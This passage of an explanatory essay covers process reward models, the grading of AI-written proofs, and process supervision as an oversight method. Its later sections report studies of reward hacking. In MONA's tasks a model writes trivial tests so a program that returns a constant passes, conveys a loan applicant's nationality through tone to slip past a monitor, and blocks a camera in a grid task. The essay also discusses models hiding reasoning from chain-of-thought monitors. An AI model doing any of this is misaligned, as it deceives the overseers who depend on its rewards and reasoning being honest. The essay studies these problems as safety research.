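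*GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) defines a PRM as a function that both divides a solution into steps and gives each step a reward. An ORM is then a PRM that treats the whole solution as one step. Under this definition, two PRMs with identical judgement can give different results because they divide the text differently.

Simple text rules are the most common way to divide solutions into steps, according to *PDCR* (2026). Yang and colleagues found that splitting at blank lines broke up connected ideas and produced too many steps in long solutions. They had a language model redivide about 2,000 solutions into self-contained units, then fine-tuned their policy to write in such units. This requires control of the policy, so someone checking another developer's model has to divide whatever text it produces.

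### Errors that no single step contains

A proof can fail even though each of its lines is true. Take the claim that n² + n is even for every whole number n, and suppose a policy writes:

- Let n = 2k.
- Then n² + n = 4k² + 2k = 2(2k² + k).
- So n² + n is even.

The proof never considers odd n. If it ended with "which proves the claim for every n", a labeller could mark that sentence as the first error, because it doesn't follow. The label would then be at the end of the proof, although the fix belongs at the beginning. Without that sentence, no line is false, and a PRM that checks steps individually could give every step a high score.

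Steps that rely on unproved assumptions or change the statement being proved are also hard to label. A proof may use a property that isn't given in the problem, or show that something holds for infinitely many numbers when it has to hold for all of them. A grader can only notice these errors by comparing the proof with the problem. Monte Carlo labels can't help, because a proof has no final answer to compare with a reference.

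*AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) covers proofs by five models for the six problems of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). A proof earned 7 points if the argument was complete and 0 if it left any "load-bearing" step unproved. Whether a step is load-bearing depends on the rest of the proof, so a grader can't tell from the step alone. Claude Fable 5 completed the contest in both agent setups tested, while sub-frontier models did not solve Problem 3 in any of their 18 runs in those setups.

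For each proof, one frontier model wrote it, a different one audited the run, and three former IMO medallists reviewed the audits. The scores are therefore less independent than scores from people who grade the proofs themselves. The scores also don't show how many proofs failed because of a gap rather than a false statement.

*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) makes a more direct comparison with human graders by testing ProofGrader, a grader built on OpenAI's o3 model, against expert scores for proofs by several language models. ProofGrader scored 10.8% of the proofs more than one point too high and 12.2% more than one point too low. It made the most errors on proofs by o3 itself, possibly because it is biased towards writing like its own or because those proofs are harder to grade.

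A manual review of 50 proofs with large disagreements found several that ProofGrader had given high marks although their central claim was false. These proofs looked complete, with the expected sections, lemmas and final condition. One was o3's attempt at a problem from the 2025 Asian Pacific Mathematics Olympiad. Several of its manipulations were correct, but it rewrote a key condition incorrectly and concluded that a whole range of values always worked.

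That mistake is in a specific step, so a careful step-by-step check could have found it. A grader who judges the whole proof can detect a missing case, but can also overlook a false line because the proof's structure is familiar. A grader needs to check both the individual steps and the whole proof, and good results on one kind of error are little evidence of good results on the other.

### Mathematics that few people can check

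In research mathematics, it is also hard to find people who can judge the steps. When OpenAI shared its attempts at ten research problems in February 2026, it acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. In October it released 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). An unreleased model had produced most of the mathematics, and the release was far larger than experts could review quickly.

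OpenAI calls the manuscripts raw research data and acknowledges that results without a Lean proof may contain errors. About 42% of the main results have a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). An earlier and much smaller release, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, included Lean proofs of every result.

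The first corrections came within a day. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. It revised 14 others, repairing proofs in some and clarifying statements in others, according to Retraction Watch. OpenAI says it found the problems in an internal audit, while Infobae credits outside experts.

A sign error is a local mistake, which is what a first-error label is meant to record. The difficulty is that someone has to understand the surrounding mathematics well enough to see that the sign is wrong. One missed sign can invalidate several papers. The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts are 2.4% of the total, but this isn't an estimate of the error rate, because it counts only what people had found in the first day and some of the revisions were minor.

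That rate is hard to guess because of how OpenAI selected the results. Free Press Journal reported in *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* that the model attempted about 4,000 problems. To use invented numbers, suppose it correctly solved 300 of them and the checks before publication let through 2% of the 3,700 failed attempts. Then 74 of the 374 published results, or about one in five, would be wrong. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, therefore has good reason to ask OpenAI to publish the unsolved problems too. He expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

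Even experts in the field may be unable to label the steps. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician described a senior colleague who found the paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible. Under OpenAI's instructions for PRM800K, a step is labelled Bad if checking it takes pencil and paper. Much human research would also fail that standard, so it can't be used to label work at this level.

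Lean can verify that a theorem is true without anyone following the written proof, but this doesn't label the written proof's steps. In September 2026, OpenAI published a paper and a Lean proof giving a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge later showed that the Lean proof doesn't match the argument in the paper, as Hindustan Times reported in *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, Lean's acceptance of one proof is no evidence of whether the individual steps of the other are correct.

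Later checks have also focused on the formal statements. In October OpenAI claimed, in a 1,147-page manuscript, to have proved that Yang–Mills theory, a framework used in particle physics, has a rigorous mathematical foundation. *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, a blog post strongly critical of the claim, describes the first assessments as mainly checks that the Lean version matches the claims made in words. That is a sensible place to start, but it leaves the written argument largely unexamined.

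Three specialists agreed to check another October claim, a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns how fast algorithms can solve certain problems. Two of them had helped formulate the hypothesis in 1999, according to Inc. Russia. Labelling a dataset like PRM800K would require many more people with this kind of expertise.

### Reasoning in vectors instead of text

Some models do part of their reasoning without writing it down. COCONUT is a training method that gradually replaces written steps with vectors, the lists of numbers a network computes internally. The model uses each vector as its next input and returns to ordinary text only for the answer.

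In *Towards Inference-time Scaling for Continuous Space Reasoning*, Wang, Vu and colleagues (2025) trained a COCONUT version of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on GSM8K problems. The model reasoned in six vectors per problem, and they treated each vector as a step. It normally produces the same vectors each time it is given the same problem, so they randomly switched off parts of the network to get different attempts.

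Monte Carlo labelling still works in this setting. The researchers sampled ten completions after each vector, computed hard and soft labels as for written steps, and trained a PRM on those labels. The PRM had to start from the same COCONUT model, because another network can't interpret that model's vectors.

The resulting PRM helped only a little. Choosing among 16 attempts, it got 33.4% of the test problems right, compared with 31.1% for a single attempt and 32.2% for majority voting. At least one of the 16 attempts was right for 42.6% of the problems, so the PRM missed most of the possible gain. Wang, Vu and colleagues found that the vectors from correct and incorrect reasoning were too similar for the reward model to separate well. They attribute this to COCONUT's training, which rewards right answers but doesn't encourage the vectors to differ in a useful way. A larger model or different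 training might produce vectors that are easier to score.

Better scores would still measure only the chance of success. A person, model judge or proof checker can't label a vector valid or invalid, because it contains no readable claim to check. A reader can check the mathematics in a written step, even though the step may be an inaccurate account of how the model reached its answer. If the Monte Carlo label drops after the fourth vector, researchers know roughly where the attempt started to fail, but they can't tell whether the model miscalculated, forgot a condition or misunderstood the problem.

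## What correct steps show when a model's goals are unknown

Checking a written step shows whether that step is right, but some AI safety researchers hoped that rewarding steps could also help people oversee a system whose goals they don't know. They argue that if training rewards each step only for its own merit, the policy gains no reward by influencing what happens later. Only some step rewards in mathematics work this way. The argument also doesn't cover goals that a model already has, or reasoning that never appears in the written steps.

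### The argument for rewarding steps

Uesato and colleagues describe a hypothetical assistant that talks to the same people many times. An assistant trained to maximise total user satisfaction may nudge people towards preferences that are easier to satisfy, because they will then report more satisfaction. Safety researchers call this tampering, where a system corrupts the source of its own feedback.

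Suppose people rate each action by itself, and training uses only that rating. The assistant could still change someone's preferences, but training wouldn't favour the action that caused the change, because the higher ratings that followed wouldn't count towards it. The alternative is to penalise tampering, which works only when people notice it.

In Ought's *The spectrum* (2022), Stuhlmüller and Byun make a similar case for AI systems in general, summarised as "supervise process, not outcomes". Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it, not because they had watched similar telescopes succeed. Stuhlmüller and Byun want people to be able to trust AI for the same kind of reason. For example, an AI business adviser would learn from decisions that look good to a supervisor in advance, rather than from the profits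 that follow. Holden Karnofsky also wrote about the idea, and according to *Thoughts on Process-Based Supervision*, he got it mainly from Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher.

The argument has four premises:

1. The reward for a step comes from judging that step, not from what happens after it.
2. Training makes a step more or less likely only because of that step's own reward.
3. The overseer can tell good steps from bad ones.
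4. The steps that the overseer reads are the ones that determine what the system does.

If all four are true, training never favours a step that the overseer would reject, whatever that step might achieve later. This works even if the overseer doesn't know the policy's goals.

Uesato and colleagues presented the risk of tampering as a reason for process supervision, but said the argument still needed empirical support. It can't be tested on grade-school mathematics, because a policy that only writes solutions has no user to influence or sensor to disable.

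### Which step rewards fit the argument

Many of the step rewards in mathematics depend on expected results, so they don't satisfy the first premise.

| Step reward | What determines it | Does it reward later results? |
|---|---|---|
| Human validity label | A person's judgement of the step | No |
| Proof checker's verdict | Whether the step follows from the formal assumptions | No |
| Judge that reads only the steps so far | The judge's opinion of the step | No |
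| Judge that also reads later steps, such as GPRM | The judge's opinion of the step, given what follows | Partly |
| Monte Carlo label | How many continuations reach the right answer | Yes |
| Progress | The change in a prover's chance of success | Yes |
| Implicit reward | What a model has learned from final-answer labels | Yes |

Suppose a solution to 12 × 15 − 30 opens with "The answer is 150". A completer given this line will probably end on 150, so the line gets a high Monte Carlo label although it justifies nothing. Someone labelling steps for validity could reject it as unsupported. A PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels has the same problem, even though it is given only the steps so far.

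Validity labels aren't enough either if training passes later rewards back to earlier steps. With summed credit, an early step earns more credit if it makes later steps more likely to score well, even if its own score is unchanged. PURE's minimum rule doesn't remove this incentive, because an early step's credit can still depend on the lowest score after it.

Uesato and colleagues avoided the problem by treating each step as a separate episode. At every step, their policy generated 96 candidates, and the solution continued from the one the PRM scored highest. The scores of later steps did not affect the choice. Their experiment therefore fits the argument better than much of the later work that trains policies on PRM scores.

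### Testing the incentive outside mathematics

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested the claim about incentives at Google DeepMind. MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the policy learns to choose the action at time $t$ that maximises

$$r_t + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k>t} \gamma^{\,k-t}\, r_k\Big],$$

where $r_k$ is the reward at time $k$ and $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards. With MONA, the policy instead learns to maximise

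$$r_t^{I} + r_t^{A}.$$

Here $r_t^{I}$ is the immediate reward and $r_t^{A}$ is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The policy can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that look useful to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that training with MONA gives the policy no incentive to control later states or rewards. MONA does leave the policy an incentive to mislead the overseer.

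The method targets multi-step reward hacking, in which two or more actions together earn an undeserved reward that none of them would earn alone. The researchers built three tasks where this is possible. In the first, Gemini 1.5 Flash writes ten tests for a programming problem and then writes a program. A language model rewards tests that are valid and correct, without checking whether they cover the problem. The program's reward depends on how many tests it passes. If the problem is to return the largest number in a list, ten correct tests that all have the answer 7 would earn full reward, and a program that always returns 7 would pass them.

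The model learned this kind of trick under ordinary reinforcement learning. It earned high rewards, but its programs did badly on separate, high-quality tests. With MONA, the model earned less reward but wrote better programs.

In the second task, the model rewrites a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then makes a decision using only the rewritten text. In the artificial data, the applicant's cash flow predicts the correct decision 70% of the time, and nationality predicts it every time. A monitor penalises any mention of nationality in the rewritten text. The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning made better decisions than it could have made without nationality, yet the monitor's penalties stayed below 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1.

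The model had learned to convey nationality through tone. It wrote that a Welsh woman with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113 had "a very low debt-to-income ratio". When the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English", it wrote instead that the extremely low margin needed careful consideration. The model trained with MONA performed about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality didn't affect its decisions.

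The third task is a small grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. Pushing a box into the hole earns 1 point, and every move subtracts 0.01. The task should end after one box is in the hole, but the policy can block the camera with a box and then push both boxes in. If later rewards aren't discounted, this increases the total reward whenever it takes fewer than 100 extra moves. A policy that planned far enough ahead learned to do this, while the one trained with MONA pushed in a single box.

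Both training methods in each comparison used the same step rewards, so the results show that rewarding steps doesn't by itself prevent this kind of reward hacking, and that how training assigns credit also matters. They don't show how often such hacking would occur in realistic training, because the researchers designed all three tasks to make it possible and the language tasks had only two steps each. In the grid task, the approval came from a policy that already behaved as intended, which a developer wouldn't normally have.

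### When approval depends on results

Farquhar and colleagues then changed the source of approval in the loan task. A separate model, which they didn't train further, used each rewritten application to make a loan decision, and the result of that decision became the reward for the rewriting. Multi-step reward hacking returned. The policy learned to convey nationality through tone, which changed the other model's decisions.

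Monte Carlo labels work in much the same way, with the completer as the separate model. Farquhar and colleagues cite Math-Shepherd when they list methods that MONA can't use. The danger is probably smaller in mathematics, where the text that best helps a completer is usually correct mathematics. In the loan task, the most helpful text contained information that the policy was supposed to remove.

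"MONA: Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval Can Mitigate Reward Hacking" recommends that the overseer predict how useful an action will be without seeing what follows. PRM800K's labellers did something similar when they judged whether a step made progress, although they knew the final answer. If the overseer instead lets the whole task run and rewards each action by the result, MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

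MONA also doesn't prevent a single action from earning an undeserved reward. In the programming task, the model could still write a program that recognises each test and returns the expected output. Many failures in PRM training are of this kind, including the reply "Thank you." that earned a high score.

MONA's protection also depends on step size. Farquhar and colleagues advise developers to keep each step small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately. If a policy writes its entire solution as one step, as some policies trained on PRM scores did, MONA places no limit on planning within that step. Developers would have to set the step boundaries themselves.

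### The claim of a negative alignment tax

An alignment tax is the performance lost by choosing a safer method. Lightman and colleagues claimed that process supervision has a negative alignment tax, because they considered their PRM safer and it selected more correct answers than the ORM. They hoped this would encourage developers to adopt process supervision.

That result came from choosing among solutions generated by a fixed policy, so it didn't test the training incentives that the safety argument concerns. It also doesn't account for the cost of the human labels. Lightman and colleagues said they didn't know whether the advantage would extend beyond mathematics. Lee and colleagues later found no such advantage across 14 subjects, though their step labels came from a language model.

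Ought had expected process supervision to be at a disadvantage. Stuhlmüller and Byun concede that training a whole system on results could almost always improve any single measure of performance. In computer vision and language processing, systems trained this way had already replaced more structured ones. Process supervision also requires people to understand the work. Uesato and colleagues cite computer chip design, where power consumption and area are easy to measure but judging each design decision takes expert knowledge.

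Farquhar and colleagues expect MONA to earn less reward than ordinary reinforcement learning almost by definition. They give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that baffled top players before it turned out to be brilliant, and that an overseer would probably not have approved. In Go, winning is exactly what the developers want, so losing such moves is a real drawback. But in MONA's programming task, the measured reward was flawed, and the model that earned less of it wrote better programs.

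How much performance is lost to safer training depends partly on how well the outcome measure captures what people want. In ordinary mathematics, a reliable answer key captures most of it, so there is less for safer training to improve. In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on current systems because developers could probably still detect and correct reward hacking before it caused serious harm.

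### Valid steps can serve different goals

Suppose a user asks an assistant which of two phone plans is cheaper over 15 months. The assistant writes that plan A costs £12 a month with a £30 discount, that 12 × 15 − 30 = 150, and that plan B costs £160. It concludes that plan A is cheaper on these charges. Every line is correct, but the assistant has left out plan A's £25 joining fee.

An assistant that overlooked the fee could write the same lines as one whose goal is to sell plan A. Validity labels for each line can't distinguish between the two, because validity doesn't determine which problem the assistant should solve or which facts it should include. Checking the whole answer against the contracts could reveal the missing fee, but not why the assistant left it out.

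Bayes' rule makes this more precise. If $E$ is the observation that every step is valid, then

$$\frac{P(\text{intended goal} \mid E)}{P(\text{other goal} \mid E)} = \frac{P(\text{intended goal})}{P(\text{other goal})} \times \frac{P(E \mid \text{intended goal})}{P(E \mid \text{other goal})}.$$

The last fraction compares how often policies with each goal would write only valid steps. If the rates are equal, the fraction is 1 and seeing only valid steps provides no evidence about the goal, however many solutions someone checks. This is a realistic possibility in mathematics, because solving the problem correctly may also serve some other goal.

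Uesato and colleagues expected process and outcome supervision to agree more closely in mathematics than elsewhere. A false step usually makes it harder to reach the right answer, whereas manipulating a user may make a high satisfaction rating easier to get. Mathematics is therefore convenient for comparing training methods, but it is poorly suited to studying what a policy does when bad behaviour increases its reward.

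The original argument is only that training won't reward hidden plans, so it doesn't require step labels to reveal goals. But a model may already have unwanted goals from earlier training, and Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that such a model might pursue reward hacks even if its current training gives it no incentive to.

### Are the written steps the real reasoning?

A written explanation is faithful if it describes what determined the answer. Uesato and colleagues warned that written steps need not be faithful, because most of the reasoning happens inside the network. In their face-mask example, the model did the right multiplication but wrote nonsense about what the numbers meant, which gives some reason to doubt that written steps are faithful.

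Ought describes a similar problem in MuZero, a system that learned to play Go, chess and shogi. One part of MuZero looks like a model of how the game changes after each move, but because training optimises the whole system for results, what this part computes need not match anything in the game. Similarly, a policy trained only on final answers could write steps that help it reach an answer without meaning what they appear to mean.

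One way to test faithfulness is to change a possible influence and see whether the answer changes. If it does, a faithful explanation should mention that influence. In MONA's loan task, after ordinary reinforcement learning, changing the nationality greatly reduced the accuracy of the decisions, yet the rewritten text almost never triggered the monitor, so that text was a poor guide to what determined the decision.

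Measurements from 2026 address a related question, whether models can deliberately control their chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning they write before answering. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes a benchmark with more than 14,000 tasks. In one, the model has to answer a genetics question without using the word "chromosome" in its CoT. Across more than 13 models, success ranged from 0.1% for DeepSeek R1 to 36.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and most models stayed below 10%. When the instruction applied to the final output instead, the models succeeded between 37.8% and 69.3% of the time.

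OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reports that GPT-5.4 Thinking controlled its chain of thought (CoT) only 0.3% of the time when the CoT was 10,000 characters long. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised success by at most four percentage points. OpenAI presents this limitation as reassuring, because a model that can't control its CoT should find it harder to hide its intentions there.

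But a model's low control over its CoT doesn't show that the CoT is faithful. A model could be unable to avoid a word on request and still leave out something that influenced its answer. It could also learn in training to leave things out without being told to, as the loan model did. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers reduced control by more than a factor of ten. This may be partly because such training doesn't reward following instructions inside the CoT. If so, rewarding the CoT directly could have a different effect.

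Neither the loan task nor the control benchmark measures how often the written steps of a mathematical solution actually produced its answer. A PRM can't measure this either, since its only input is the text.

### Rewarding reasoning and monitoring it

Developers also read a model's chain of thought for signs of bad behaviour. In OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), monitorability means how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that cheats is easier to monitor if it writes that it intends to.

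Rewarding a model's reasoning may make that reasoning less useful as evidence of its goals. Suppose a policy writes, "I can't prove this lemma, so I'll state it confidently and move on." A PRM would probably give that sentence a low score. The policy could respond by proving the lemma, but it could also delete the sentence and keep the unsupported claim. If the PRM doesn't detect the gap, deleting the sentence raises the reward and removes the clearest evidence of the problem. MONA wouldn't prevent this, because the higher reward comes within a single step.

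According to OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, grading a model's chain of thought (CoT) directly is one of the clearest risks to monitorability. OpenAI has a policy against this, but a new automated system found that graders had accidentally scored CoTs in some training runs. The affected models were GPT-5.4 Thinking, the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, GPT-5.3 mini and GPT-5.4 mini.

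OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability in these models, though it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. The AI safety organisation Redwood Research mostly agreed with this analysis in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. The incident suggests that some CoT grading doesn't necessarily cause obvious damage. It is weaker evidence about a training run in which a PRM scores every step, because the reward would put much more pressure on the reasoning.

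MONA's loan task is also weaker evidence of this danger than it first appears. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, so that mentioning nationality earned points, but the model still conveyed it only through tone. They think the model was already inclined before training to avoid mentioning nationality. The task shows that a policy can hide information from a monitor, but the monitor's penalty didn't cause the hiding.

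OpenAI's guidelines of 29 September 2026 recommend hiding a model's step-by-step reasoning from automated graders, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. This seems to conflict with the earlier view of Lightman and colleagues, also at OpenAI, that rewarding reasoning people endorse is inherently safer, but the two positions address different risks. Lightman and colleagues wanted to avoid rewarding bad reasoning that leads to good results, while the newer guidelines are meant to keep the reasoning informative for monitors.

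### Grading a proof without grading the reasoning

One reply is that checking a proof is different from policing the reasoning behind it. A journal referee checks every line of a proof without asking for the author's notes. Similarly, a PRM could score the steps of a model's final solution without using its CoT in training. This would encourage the policy to write valid proofs without directly rewarding it for making its CoT look better.

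The policies of Uesato and colleagues and Lightman and colleagues wrote a single text that was both the reasoning and the solution, so this separation wasn't possible. Current reasoning models usually write a long CoT and then a separate answer. DeepSeekMath-V2's verifier, which grades proofs, fits the proposal well. The PRM that Yang, He and colleagues trained to score every step of long, self-correcting solutions doesn't fit it well if a monitor also needs to read those solutions.

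Step rewards are appealing largely because they show where a long attempt went wrong, but a PRM that reads only the finished proof can't show which part of the CoT led to an error. A valid proof also doesn't show how the model found it. The model may have guessed the result, or learned it from a source it doesn't mention, and then written a proof that works.

Grading the proof could still change the CoT indirectly, because the same network writes both. A model that learns to leave doubts out of its proofs may start leaving them out of its reasoning too. Models control their final output much better than their CoT, which suggests that they treat the two texts differently, but habits learned in one may still carry over to the other. A direct test would be to train one copy of a model on proof grades and another only on checked answers, then give both copies new problems containing the same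 hint and compare how often each mentions using it in its CoT.
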